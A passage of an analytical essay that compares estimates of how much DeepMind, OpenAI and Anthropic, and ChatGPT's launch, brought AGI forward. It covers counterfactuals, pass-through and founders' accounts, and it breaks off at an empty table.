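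He seems to be right about that. Suppose progress feeds on itself, so that the field's speed depends only on how far it has got. An event that moves the field forward by three months then brings every later milestone, including AGI, three months closer. If capabilities double every year, a field with this head start is 19% ahead of where it would otherwise be on any given day. If they double every three months, it is 100% ahead. The feedback makes the gap in capabilities much larger, but in both cases the field would have reached the same point three months later without the head start. Anything that runs on its own schedule, such as steady improvement in chips, makes the gap in time smaller.

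The shift can exceed N months only if the release permanently changes the speed of the field. An early launch might do this by starting a race that a later launch wouldn't have started. But it's hard to see why Google would have ignored a popular chatbot built on GPT-4 in March 2023, given how strongly it reacted to one built on an older model in November 2022.

The critic could have made a better argument by focusing on Anthropic's ongoing competition rather than on ChatGPT's launch date, which was a single event. If AGI would otherwise be ten years away and an extra competitor makes the whole field 5% faster throughout, AGI comes nearly six months sooner. The critic touched on this in saying that one more serious company shows others that competition is possible and encourages them to invest. Nobody knows whether 5% is close to right, but unlike the effect of an early launch, this kind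 of effect could grow beyond 3–5 months.

Anthropic would have a much larger effect on the time to AGI if AI made its researchers four times as fast than if its main influence were competitive pressure on OpenAI. Its documentation for Mythos Preview, a model it released in 2026, discusses a fourfold gain in employees' productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is sceptical of the number. The post's author would radically shorten their timelines if it were literally true, but finds it unclear what Anthropic means by productivity and how firmly the company stands behind the figure.

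### Before and after ChatGPT

In his last reply, Karnofsky said that circumstances mattered more than any of these points. In mid-2022 he had been quite a bit more negative about careful AI labs because he worried about the kind of acceleration the critic described. By the time he wrote the playbook, ChatGPT was out, and he thought one more competitor would add much less to it. He said the downsides had kept shrinking since then, but he remained ambivalent.

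Karnofsky concedes more here than he seems to, because the critic's estimate covers a period that began before ChatGPT, when Karnofsky himself was worried. His later view is about whether people should support such a lab now, and someone can think they should while also thinking the lab did real damage in 2022.

It also means that the critic's figure shouldn't be treated as a rate. If every nine months of Anthropic's existence shortened the time to AGI by 3–5 months, the following three years would have shortened it by another 12 to 20. But a launch like ChatGPT's can only happen once, and the number of serious competitors has grown. Adding a second company probably changes the leader's behaviour more than adding a fifth.

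Competition between the two companies has nevertheless continued, with each responding to the other. According to Daily Sabah, three people told Reuters that Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Anthropic therefore seems to have changed course after seeing o1 and caught up within months, which the release dates alone couldn't show. In late 2025 Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI put more resources into its own product, Codex. The head of Arena, a company that compares AI models, said that whenever either company releases something, people bet that the other will soon follow.

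Each of these reactions probably brought some product forward, but it is less clear whether they brought AGI forward. A company that moves researchers from one promising method to another loses the work they would have done on the first, and programming tools were an obvious product for OpenAI to pursue anyway. On the other hand, AI that writes software also helps to build AI, so a race in programming tools may speed up AGI more than a race to launch a chatbot.

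### What people said in 2025

By July 2025, Karnofsky had joined Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Wiblin asked him whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would feel less pressure and slow down if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky thought progress would slow mostly because Anthropic's researchers would no longer be contributing. He expected the other companies to be delighted, since they would be more likely to win and could recruit more easily.

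He then imagined that everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies and AI capabilities work altogether. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because plenty of companies that want to win and don't believe in the risks, or don't care about them, would take up the investment and much of the talent. He would have liked slower progress, other things being equal, but thought the withdrawal would do harm on balance.

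Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president. 80,000 Hours notes that her role gives him a big financial interest in the company's success and makes it impossible for people to see him as independent wherever he works. Readers can still check his reasoning, but his judgement of what counts as slight deserves less weight than a disinterested person's.

He gave no number, and "slight" could describe a wide range of delays. If worried people do a tenth of the useful work on AI capabilities and AGI is five years away, then AGI would arrive nearly seven months later if they all left and nobody replaced them. If others made up for half of the loss, it would arrive about three months later. Many people would call either delay slight, yet both are much longer than Christiano's estimate of 1–4 weeks for ChatGPT.

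Karnofsky's scenario also starts in 2025, with worried people leaving a field that already had rich companies, a proven method and hundreds of millions of users. It has little bearing on a world in which they had stayed out from the beginning, with no GPT-3 from OpenAI and perhaps no OpenAI. A person can accept his answer and still believe that the same people brought AGI years closer before 2023.

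His picture of the other companies is in some tension with his answer about pressure. A company that mainly wants to win has strong reason to rush when it fears being beaten, as OpenAI apparently did in November 2022. Removing a rival should reduce that fear. His answer is more convincing if the remaining rivals are enough to keep everyone hurrying, which was more plausible in 2025 than in 2022.

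*Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously*, written a few months earlier, in March 2025, by a member of the team that runs LessWrong, was much more critical of Anthropic than Karnofsky was but came to a similar conclusion about the present. The author argued that Anthropic was shortening timelines "at least a little", though not by very much. Few companies were really at the frontier, so Anthropic's presence put some extra pressure on OpenAI to release products with less care. This would be true even if OpenAI cared nothing about catastrophic risks, because companies also delay launches to fix bugs, and they are more willing to skip those delays when they fear being scooped.

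The author judged the past more harshly. They thought Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic had probably shortened timelines significantly. They were angry about this but didn't think it should decide what Anthropic did next. They worried more that Anthropic would make the race worse without shortening it. By openly aiming to automate AI research and gain a lasting advantage, Anthropic might persuade more companies and governments to race and to treat one another as enemies.

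A commenter whom the author addressed as Ryan expected Anthropic to be about three months behind the leader at the critical time, as a median guess. If so, Anthropic could affect when the first AGI arrives only by influencing other companies, since one of them would get there first anyway. But Anthropic's position has improved since then, at least in programming. If it ends up in the lead, removing it would delay AGI until the next company got there, and catch-up times since GPT-4 suggest that the delay would usually be months.

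The harshest assessment in 2025 came from a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who said their essay wasn't a balanced analysis. They argued that Anthropic's founders had acted as moderate accelerationists, first by scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor. They thought each of these had shortened timelines so much that nothing else the founders did could make up for it. They did not estimate the total effect in months or years, but guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years.

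The essay's evidence suggests that the founding of Anthropic shortened the time to AGI far less than its founders' earlier work did. Drawing on Hao's book, the author says Amodei pressed OpenAI to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of the best available chips at once, when people considered a few dozen a lot and some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. That is good evidence that he made a difference to GPT-3, but GPT-3 came out before Anthropic existed, so it can't be part of an estimate for Anthropic. For the later years, the author lists Claude's ability to read long documents, a model that programmers liked, and an early agent that could operate a web browser, but admits that none of them was a major advance on what others had.

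### An extra year or two

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to coordinate the speed of AI development and wrote of gaining "an extra year or two". He was referring to time gained in the future if all the leading companies slowed down together, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much Anthropic or anyone else has already shortened the time to AGI.

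If one company drops out, the delay depends on how quickly others fill the gap, and might be only a few weeks. If all the companies slow down for a year under an agreement that holds, nobody fills the gap, so AGI is delayed by about a year. Someone can therefore consistently believe that Anthropic's existence hardly affects the date of AGI and that an agreement including Anthropic would affect it a great deal. Amodei's essay is also weak evidence against the 2023 critic's view that competing at the frontier would keep a lab from calling for a slowdown, although the essay came three years later and calling for a slowdown is easier than carrying one out.

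A year of delay may also be worth more close to AGI than it was earlier. In the discussion under *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously*, Ryan defined a one-year pause as any arrangement that devotes a year's worth of delay to safety. A company could stop for a year and put all its resources into safety work, or put half of its researchers and computers into it for two years, around the time when AI can do all of AI research by itself. He guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-run pause would cut the risk from around 40% with a token effort to 20%. During a pause that late, researchers would have the dangerous systems to study and capable AI to help them, which nobody had in 2022.

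A company can take such a pause alone only if it is far enough ahead. If Anthropic is three months behind, it would need its competitors to pause as well.

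## DeepMind and the founders' own accounts

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much DeepMind alone moved the date of AGI, even though it is five years older than OpenAI. Its critics can't point to an equivalent of ChatGPT, because the systems that made DeepMind famous played games and people outside the company couldn't use them. If DeepMind sped up the field, it probably did so mostly by making other people take AGI seriously, which happened gradually over a decade. An estimate would have to start in 2010 and guess how the field would have developed without DeepMind, including what Google would have done if it hadn't bought the company in 2014.

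DeepMind's methods also seem to have mattered less for language models than OpenAI's. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) lists the techniques behind the ten largest publicly documented language models and traces each one to the company that published it first. Google's other AI labs, whose contributions included the transformer, ranked far ahead of everyone else. Developers had adopted OpenAI's techniques about a third as often as Google's, and DeepMind came fourth, behind Meta. But this count leaves out the effect of one company's example on another. Cottier and colleagues also found that OpenAI rapidly matched the amount of computation DeepMind had used for its AlphaGo systems, which OpenAI's researchers could have taken as a target without using any of DeepMind's methods.

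### Leads that didn't last

The best-known judgement of DeepMind's role in shortening timelines is qualitative. Scott Alexander (2023) argued in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that DeepMind thought it was establishing a lead in 2008, but OpenAI caught up. (DeepMind was founded in 2010.) OpenAI then thought it had a lead in language models, but Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable models within a few months. In his view, all this research "moved everyone forward together and burned timelines for no reason".

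Alexander was answering an argument for racing that he guessed people at OpenAI believed. Suppose a careful lab is two years ahead of its careless rivals and can use up that lead at any time by stopping to do safety research. Under this argument, the lab should go at full speed until just before AI becomes dangerous, because its researchers would then have two years to study systems far more informative than chatbots. The plan fails if the lead has disappeared by then.

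Alexander was right that leads have been short. The gap between GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher was a little longer than "a few months", though a two-year lead would have been unusual. But short leads don't show that anyone shortened the time to AGI. If Google had been about to build the same thing anyway, OpenAI would have lost its lead quickly without having sped anyone up. Alexander's whole claim holds only if rivals could follow quickly but would have been slow to start on their own. That is roughly what Cottier concluded about DeepMind and Google in 2020, although he put the speedup at only six months.

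Alexander also cites a much larger shift, in which the forecasting site Metaculus moved its date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031 over about a year. That left safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. He thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. Even if they hadn't, the 12 years wouldn't be an estimate of OpenAI's effect. Forecasters bring a date forward when a company speeds up the field, but also when they learn that the field was already further along than they thought, as many people did when they first tried ChatGPT.

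He was much harder on OpenAI than on DeepMind. In the early 2010s, he recalls, people worried about AI mainly wanted to avoid a race. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so they hoped everyone could leave it to go slowly, get things right and avoid hype. He blames Musk for ruining this plan by founding OpenAI. If he is right, DeepMind did little damage while it was alone. But it could only stay alone if it didn't alarm or inspire anyone else into starting a rival, so its effect on the date of AGI depends on whether it led to OpenAI's founding.

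### How DeepMind got its early money

In 2010 few investors would have considered a company that aimed to build AGI. Hassabis wanted to reach Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook. Hodson reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology, and that the lecture was a pretext for a minute with Thiel. According to LittleSis, a website that tracks connections between powerful people, Thiel funded the conference and Eliezer Yudkowsky hosted it. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was one of the first people to argue at length that AI could destroy humanity.

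Hassabis had also planned what to say. At a party at Thiel's house, he talked about chess and why the bishop and the knight are equally valuable but have different strengths. Thiel invited him back the next day with Legg and Suleyman and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, citing the New York Times.

So a leading figure in AI safety did help DeepMind get its money, but mainly by providing the occasion for the meeting with Thiel. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Thiel invested because he was afraid of AI. We also can't tell from them how long DeepMind would have taken to find another backer. Someone willing to spend a year preparing for one meeting would presumably have tried other investors, and might have found a backer within months. But with so few suitable investors, a delay of a year or two also seems possible.

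Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, invested because he was afraid of AI. Yudkowsky won him over in March 2009 during four hours at an airport restaurant, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Tallinn later backed DeepMind and joined its board. He told Semafor that his philosophy was "to displace money that doesn't care". But he played a small part in getting DeepMind started. Replying to a post called *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that he had not invested in the first round. His fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

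Whether Tallinn's investment brought AGI closer depends on whether it displaced somebody else's money, as his philosophy assumes. If it did, DeepMind would have had the same budget without him, and he didn't shorten the timeline. If DeepMind would otherwise have struggled to raise the money, he helped the company grow faster and so sped up the field. He could have gained influence over DeepMind in either case.

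Tallinn's influence was also limited. By 2023 he thought his plan had failed, because the labs he had funded were privately concerned but publicly avoided doing anything about the problem. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he said the leading companies were in a "cutthroat race" and that individual stakeholders in Anthropic had less and less voice as it grew. He credited Anthropic with restraint in delaying the release of its Mythos model, but said he had played no direct part in that. An investor gains little by admitting that his strategy failed, so his account deserves some trust. But it is about whether he could steer the labs, and he didn't say how much sooner AGI would come because of them.

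### From DeepMind to OpenAI

The evidence for the motives behind OpenAI is better. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote it privately, seven months before the company's launch, so he had less reason to polish it than he would have in an interview today.

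The email refers to Google, which owned DeepMind by then, but not specifically to DeepMind. Sutskever was more specific in a September 2017 message to Musk, which also came out in the lawsuit. He mentioned Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship and said that he and Brockman shared it. DeepMind was therefore at least part of what worried OpenAI's founders. They might still have acted if DeepMind hadn't existed, because Google had a strong AI group of its own, Google Brain, and a company with Google's money and data might have been enough to alarm them.

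Altman's email also claims that AI was going to happen anyway, in which case OpenAI would change who built it but not necessarily when. But he doesn't say when he expected Google to succeed, so "anyway" could mean the same year or twenty years later. He also had a reason to find the claim attractive, because people about to start a risky project feel better about it if they think somebody else would do it regardless.

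### From OpenAI to Anthropic

For Anthropic, the public evidence is mostly second-hand. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Amodei and the others left partly because they didn't believe OpenAI was focused enough on safety, and that while there he had pushed forward the large language models that led to ChatGPT. Since his concern for safety hadn't kept him from speeding up the technology, his motive for leaving is weak evidence of how his departure affected the pace.

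Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI, so Amodei had decided to go before Tallinn offered him anything. Tallinn went on to lead Anthropic's first big funding round, of $124 million. Amodei and his colleagues had worked on GPT-3, so they could probably have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps from someone who cared less about safety. At the time, Tallinn thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he also called it "proliferation", because another competitor might speed up development.

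Anthropic in its actual form depended on OpenAI, since its founders had worked there together and left as a group. But Amodei had worked on AI at Google before he joined OpenAI. If OpenAI had never existed, he might have stayed at Google and argued for larger language models there, with more computers and more cautious managers than he had at OpenAI.

### What the founders say about their own effect

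In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman took part in the decision to start OpenAI, so he was a direct witness on that point. He wasn't there when DeepMind raised its money, but accounts of the Singularity Summit support him. The claim "more than anyone else" depends on what would have happened without Yudkowsky, which Altman is in no better position to know than an outsider. The remark was also convenient for Altman, because he was in effect telling Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of companies like OpenAI, that he shared the blame.

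Altman has been less interested in OpenAI's effect on when AGI arrives. In his 2025 retrospective for OpenAI, he wrote that after ChatGPT and GPT-4, "AGI was no longer a crazy thing to consider". He also called releasing early versions of the technology to the public one of the company's best decisions, and said the practice had become the industry standard. If so, OpenAI changed how its rivals release their products, which is close to what critics accuse it of. But he presents this as a success and doesn't say whether AGI will come sooner as a result.

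Hassabis, by contrast, has said that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer while researchers worked on science and medicine. This fits DeepMind's record of keeping Gopher private for a year and not selling a chatbot. It is also what one would expect from someone whose company was overtaken by a rival's product. Research would have continued inside the laboratory, so AGI would have come later mainly because there was less money and competition. Hassabis didn't say how much later.

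In blog posts from around 2010, his co-founder Legg gave AGI roughly even odds of arriving by 2028, and he has kept to that forecast in later interviews. If a forecast from before the language-model boom turns out to be about right, perhaps the date depended mostly on steady trends such as cheaper computation, and no single company mattered much. But Legg may have assumed from the start that people like him would try to build AGI. Many other people also made forecasts, and the ones that still look good are mostly the ones people remember.

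Founders know better than anyone what they decided and why, and they are the only witnesses to some of the meetings. But they have an incentive to overstate their influence when they are raising money or recruiting, and they may want to understate it when someone asks whether their company has made the world more dangerous. Emails from the time are better evidence than interviews because the founders weren't yet answering critics, although they also wrote private emails to persuade each other.

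### Estimates for all three labs together

Some critics of the labs in Yudkowsky's community agree with Altman about the community's influence. Habryka told colleagues in a message on 26 January 2023, which he later published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, that people and ideas from AI safety and neighbouring communities had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought the effect on timelines was quite large, and said he would feel better about a world without any of the three, though he was quite uncertain.

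In an earlier message in the same post, he noted that people worried about AGI had been responsible for a very substantial share of progress towards it, and he took this as a sign that they had made a real difference. He thought it somewhat less likely that the same traits, such as intelligence or openness to weird ideas, had drawn people both to the worry and to the work. If that explanation is right, many of them would have worked on AI without ever hearing about the danger. One commenter named Hassabis and Sutskever among the researchers who would have been working on AI anyway.

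Other commenters put numbers on the effect:

- One thought the speedup was around five years in expectation, and was very angry about it.
- A reply that appears to be from Habryka called an expected speedup of a decade quite extreme, and gave about a 3% chance that it was more than a decade.
- Another was surprised that people were talking about only five years, having thought they had 10 to 40 in mind. This person wouldn't have given up everything LessWrong had done, including explaining the alignment problem, to get five years back.
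- The commenter who had started the exchange thought that even if the labs had given the field a ten-year head start, a world without them would reach AGI less than four years after ours.

Only the last of these has much of an argument behind it. The commenter argued that people would still have bought powerful graphics cards for video games, so hardware would have kept getting cheaper until someone persuaded an investor to pay for a large model. The field would then have caught up quickly. Four years out of ten implies a pass-through of at most 40%, and the commenter doubted that the head start was as long as ten years. The main exception would be if progress were limited by a lack of new insights, which didn't match the commenter's impression of the field.

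A later essay, *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, imagines a world in which nobody worries about AGI and none of the three labs exists. Language models spread through corporate back offices in 2025, but companies don't start spending billions on them until early 2027. With 2027 hardware they catch up quickly, and progress ends up roughly on the schedule of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. People in the essay's world pay much less attention to safety.

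The essay states that it is a story and not evidence. It also includes a development that makes it easier for the quiet world to catch up but has little to do with whether DeepMind or OpenAI exists. During the pandemic, pressure from regulators leads ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, to license its technology to several other companies, and chip production then grows much faster. Without an AI boom, chipmakers might instead have had less reason to expand, and the delay would have been longer.

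Others think the labs' sense of purpose was harder to replace than their hardware. In an online discussion around the end of 2023, one person argued that the labs had pursued AGI when the subject was almost taboo and offered little profit. If all three had shut down at that point, this person thought, AGI might have taken a few decades longer. They compared the labs to the Manhattan Project, which needed talent, money and leaders with a clear goal in the same place. Another person disagreed, replying that many inventions, such as the telephone, were made by different people at nearly the same time, and that AI had advanced about as early as the available chips allowed.

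Neither comparison works very well for 2010. Another participant pointed out that in 2009 Nvidia wouldn't give Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, a single graphics card, so even the company that now supplies the field didn't foresee its growth. That supports the idea that a few believers mattered early on. By the end of 2023, ChatGPT had been a success for a year, and Meta and others were already spending heavily, so a delay of decades seems far too long for a shutdown then.

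### Why the three figures can't be added

If OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind, and Anthropic grew out of OpenAI, then without DeepMind the other two labs might not have existed. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI arrives in January 2034, and that OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind, nor Anthropic without OpenAI.

| Lab removed | Other labs that disappear with it | AGI arrives | Timeline shift | Part of the shift not due to later labs |
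|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | April 2034 | 3 months | 3 months |
| OpenAI | Anthropic | January 2036 | 24 months | 21 months |
| DeepMind | OpenAI and Anthropic | January 2037 | 36 months | 12 months |
| Sum | | | 63 months | 36 months |

Each timeline shift correctly measures how much later AGI would arrive without that lab. But their sum, 63 months, counts Anthropic's effect three times and OpenAI's twice. Without any of the labs, AGI would arrive only 36 months later. When two labs could each have replaced the other, adding their separate shifts gives too small a total instead. Both problems probably apply to the real labs, so it isn't clear whether a simple sum would be too high or too low.

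It is also uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have existed without DeepMind. If there is a 50% chance that someone would have founded OpenAI anyway and that Anthropic would have followed, then removing DeepMind delays AGI by 12 months if they would have existed and 36 months if not, an expected delay of 24 months. Half of that expected delay comes through OpenAI and Anthropic, which Hassabis did not control.

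DeepMind also depended on earlier events. If Hassabis couldn't have found another investor, all 36 months attributed to DeepMind also count toward the effects of Thiel's decision to invest and Yudkowsky's conference. So Altman could be right that Yudkowsky accelerated AGI enormously, and the same could be true of Thiel and Hassabis.

The example suggests another reason why nobody has produced a figure for DeepMind, which is that anyone estimating its effect would first have to settle the dispute about OpenAI's. If OpenAI's shift, including Anthropic's part in it, were six months instead of 24, DeepMind's would fall from 36 months to 18.

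## Why the estimates differ

The main estimates range from about a week to seven years, and looser remarks in forum threads go as high as several decades. Much of that spread comes from people answering different questions. The table lists figures about AGI first, then about a product, then about other labs' work.

Two of the estimates are more recent than most. A commenter in an online discussion, writing in 2025 or later, thought it plausible that AGI would come 5–10 years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all stopped. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Impact Assessment Model*, last updated in February 2026, attributes a change of 6–18 months in "capability timelines" to racing. Its summary describes racing as "adding" months, which would literally mean a delay, but counts this against Anthropic, so the change is presumably a speedup. This figure deserves little weight, because the wording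 is unclear and the name of the summary field it comes from suggests that a language model wrote it.

| Who and when | What they imagine away | Date that moves | Size | Method | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, January 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1–4 weeks | Quick guess | Had worked on RLHF at OpenAI |
| Habryka, January 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 8–16 weeks, perhaps 12–24 after a later revision | Share of AI investment, plus a small chance of a huge effect | Had long warned about RLHF |
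| Christiano, later footnote | His own work, 2017–20 | AGI ("powerful AI") | A few days | "Wild guess" | Judging himself |
| Critic of Anthropic, mid-2023 | Anthropic, over nine months | AGI | 3–5 months | Guess from release dates | Wanted labs to slow down |
| Longterm Wiki, February 2026 | Racing blamed on Anthropic | "Capability timelines" | 6–18 months | Summary of a model | Not known |
| Karnofsky to 80,000 Hours, July 2025 | Everyone worried about AI leaves the companies | AI progress generally | "Slight" | Judgement | Works at Anthropic; married to its president |
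| Commenters on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, 2023 | The safety community's influence, mostly through the three labs | AGI | About 5 years on average; under 4 years; 10–40 years | Impressions; one argued from hardware | Mostly judging their own community |
| Commenter, around the end of 2023 | All three labs, from then on | AGI | A few decades | Comparison with the Manhattan Project | Not known |
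| Commenter, 2025 or later | All three labs, from then on | AGI | 5–10 years | Argument from o1 | Favoured the labs stopping |
| *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* | All three labs, and all worry about AGI | AGI | Roughly none | Fiction | Not known |
| Critic of OpenAI, May 2023 | OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and RLHF | Product: first ChatGPT-like system | 3–7 years | "Eyeballing" | Valued the lost time for safety work |
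| Commenter in the same discussion | OpenAI's releases | Product: Google's and others' own releases | About 6 months | Impression | Not known |
| Essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, 2025 | OpenAI | Product: first ChatGPT-like system | At least a few years | Historical argument | Declared critic of the labs |
| Cottier, around the start of 2023 | Rivals' knowledge of GPT-3 | Other labs: DeepMind's and Google's scaling | 6 months (1–18) | Trends and interviews | Outside researcher |
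| Cottier, same study | OpenAI's papers on scaling and GPT-3 | Other labs: first independent discovery | 6 months (1–18) | Same | Same |
| Researcher quoted by Cottier | GPT-3 | Other labs: their scaling | About 1 year | Impression | Had trained models at an AI safety lab |

The table leaves out Cottier's 11 months for how surprisingly early GPT-3 came and the 12-year drop in Metaculus's date for superintelligence, because neither number is a timeline shift.

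### What each person imagines away

Christiano and OpenAI's critic removed different things in their counterfactuals, so we would expect their estimates to differ. Christiano removed one launch but kept the work behind it, so GPT-4 still arrives 15 weeks after the removed launch date and has much the same effect. OpenAI's critic removed GPT-3 and RLHF, which leaves no GPT-4 to have that effect.

Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total AI investment more than the step from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, to ChatGPT itself. He would presumably have given a figure above his 8–16 weeks if asked about GPT-3. The gap between his estimate and that of OpenAI's critic may therefore overstate how much they disagree.

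The estimates also depend on the year in which a lab is assumed to disappear. Without DeepMind in 2010, Google would still have had Google Brain, which helped to invent the transformer. Google merged the two in 2023, so stopping DeepMind in 2025 would remove most of Google's AI research. But other labs could make up for the loss more easily in 2025 than in 2010, because they would already know that large language models work.

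People also differ on whether to consider the effect of one person leaving the AI race or of everyone like them leaving. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he saw little or no correlation between his leaving and other people leaving. He contrasted this with littering, where it makes sense to ask what would happen if everyone who thinks like you did the same. Someone who sees AI research as more like littering will consider the whole group's effect and get a much larger estimate.

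A small estimate for one researcher is compatible with a large one for the labs. In a footnote, Christiano put his own effect at a few days and counted himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI. If each of those people brought AGI forward by 3.65 days and the effects add up, together they brought it forward by a year.

### Which date moves

Karnofsky's complaint about product months and AGI months applies to several of the figures. The next table converts those figures to AGI months at three values of pass-through, the share of an earlier shift that carries over to AGI. The values are illustrative, and the people who gave the original figures didn't make these conversions.

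| Shift in an earlier date | Size | AGI shift at 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's and Google's scaling, from GPT-3 | 6 months (1–18) | 2.6 weeks (3 days to 8 weeks) | 3 months (2 weeks to 9 months) | 6 months (1–18) |
| Other labs' scaling, from GPT-3 (Cottier's interviewee) | 1 year | 5 weeks | 6 months | 1 year |
| ChatGPT's launch, if it would have waited for GPT-4 | 15 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 15 weeks |
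| Google's own releases | 6 months | 2.6 weeks | 3 months | 6 months |
| First ChatGPT-like product, without OpenAI's bets | 3–7 years | 4–8 months | 1.5–3.5 years | 3–7 years |

Even if pass-through is 10%, the delay from losing OpenAI's bets is longer than nearly all of Habryka's original range for ChatGPT. Pass-through would have to be about 1% to reduce five years to Christiano's midpoint of two and a half weeks. The choice of date alone therefore can't explain the difference between the estimates.

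Still, the authors assume very different pass-throughs, mostly without saying so. If Christiano expected GPT-4 to replace ChatGPT's effect after 15 weeks, his estimate of two and a half weeks implies a pass-through of about 0.17. The commenter who thought a ten-year head start would shorten the time to AGI by less than four years was assuming less than 0.4. OpenAI's critic assumed 1, and Anthropic's critic thought it was at least 1. The investment calculations for ChatGPT gave between 0.2 and just over 0.33.

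### How soon somebody else would have done it

In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin urged people not to do capabilities work at Anthropic, because its part in the race "makes everyone fall dead sooner and with a higher probability". One commenter replied that "Anthropic was just the middleman" and that without it, investors would still have paid for research and researchers would still have done it for money. If that were completely true, Anthropic would have had no effect on the date of AGI.

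But the same commenter also compared a world that spends $200 billion on capabilities with one that spends $210 billion, which suggests that Anthropic might add to total spending. By Christiano's conversion, that 5% increase would shorten the time to AGI by about two weeks.

A participant in the discussion about all three labs stopping took nearly the opposite view, that small teams, often working in an unpopular direction, had made many of the labs' breakthroughs. The participant doubted that somebody else would have had the idea for GPT a month later if Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper, had decided not to pursue it.

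The two views are compatible if they apply to different years. Once investors know what to pay for, they can fund another company, but they couldn't easily have done so in 2018. Even in 2020, according to Cottier, DeepMind and Google had the money to build a model like GPT-3 but lacked the conviction. The middleman argument is therefore much stronger for Anthropic in 2025 than for OpenAI before GPT-3.

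Anthropic's critic distrusted any argument that others would have done the same thing anyway, because it assumes too much certainty about what would have happened. The critic also thought that indirect effects, such as one company encouraging others to invest, are hard to predict. That is a good reason for a wide interval, but the true effect could be smaller as well as larger, since a less cautious company in Anthropic's place could have moved faster.

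Observed catch-up times don't settle how much the leading labs shortened the time to AGI, because the followers helped one another. In what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade, each follower's code, papers and models make the next one's job easier. For example, the Nvidia code that Meta built on also became a significant part of the code that the Israeli company AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the research collaboration BigScience used for their models. The Nvidia code had its origins in GPT-2, so all four followers owed something to OpenAI. Similarly, Alexander notes in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that little-known startups had Stable Diffusion and Midjourney a few months after OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E. That doesn't show whether the startups had needed DALL-E as an example.

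Some of the spread also reflects real differences between the labs, so a small figure for Anthropic and a large one for OpenAI could both be right. OpenAI's o1 showed everyone that reasoning models were worth building. The March 2025 essay by a member of LessWrong's team suggests, in the section *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, that Anthropic gives away relatively little through its research. The author couldn't recall it revealing much about reasoning models before OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed the method. If so, rivals would have known almost as much without Anthropic, though they would have felt less pressure.

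### Whether chips or ideas set the pace

Estimates of pass-through, or how much sooner AGI arrives when a product is released early, differ largely because people disagree about whether progress is limited by the price of chips or by a lack of ideas. An early product brings AGI forward much less if the limit is the price of chips.

Alexander describes a version of the first view that he guesses people at OpenAI hold. In this version, intensive research now uses up the easy improvements, so computing power becomes the limit on progress. Computing power grows slowly and visibly, which leaves more time between somewhat dangerous systems and extremely dangerous ones. Someone who believes this can agree that chatbots arrived years earlier because of OpenAI and still expect AGI at nearly the same time as it would have come otherwise.

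In an online discussion of Anthropic's founders, one commenter likewise expected that without the three labs, progress would start late but then be much faster because chips would be better. Another objected that the race after ChatGPT had led Nvidia and its suppliers to invest more in chips, but said they did not know how to model this effect. The first agreed that the boom had produced better AI hardware, but still thought a later start would lead to faster progress.

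If the objection is right, losing OpenAI's bets could delay AGI by about a year, even if AGI depended only on the price of computation. For example, if the boom came five years late but the computing power a dollar buys still grew 40% a year, a dollar would buy 5.4 times as much by then. If growth were only 30% a year without the boom, a dollar would buy 3.7 times as much, which 40% growth would reach in 3.9 years. Hardware would then be about a year behind.

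### Ranking the causes

Comparing Christiano's estimate with that of OpenAI's critic gives a rough idea of which causes matter most. The midpoints of their ranges are two and a half weeks and five years, a ratio of about 100. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the earlier changes. The second row uses two years for the lost bets, the midpoint of the one to three years that Google's record suggested.

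| Assumptions | Delay to the product | Pass-through | AGI shift |
|---|---|---|---|
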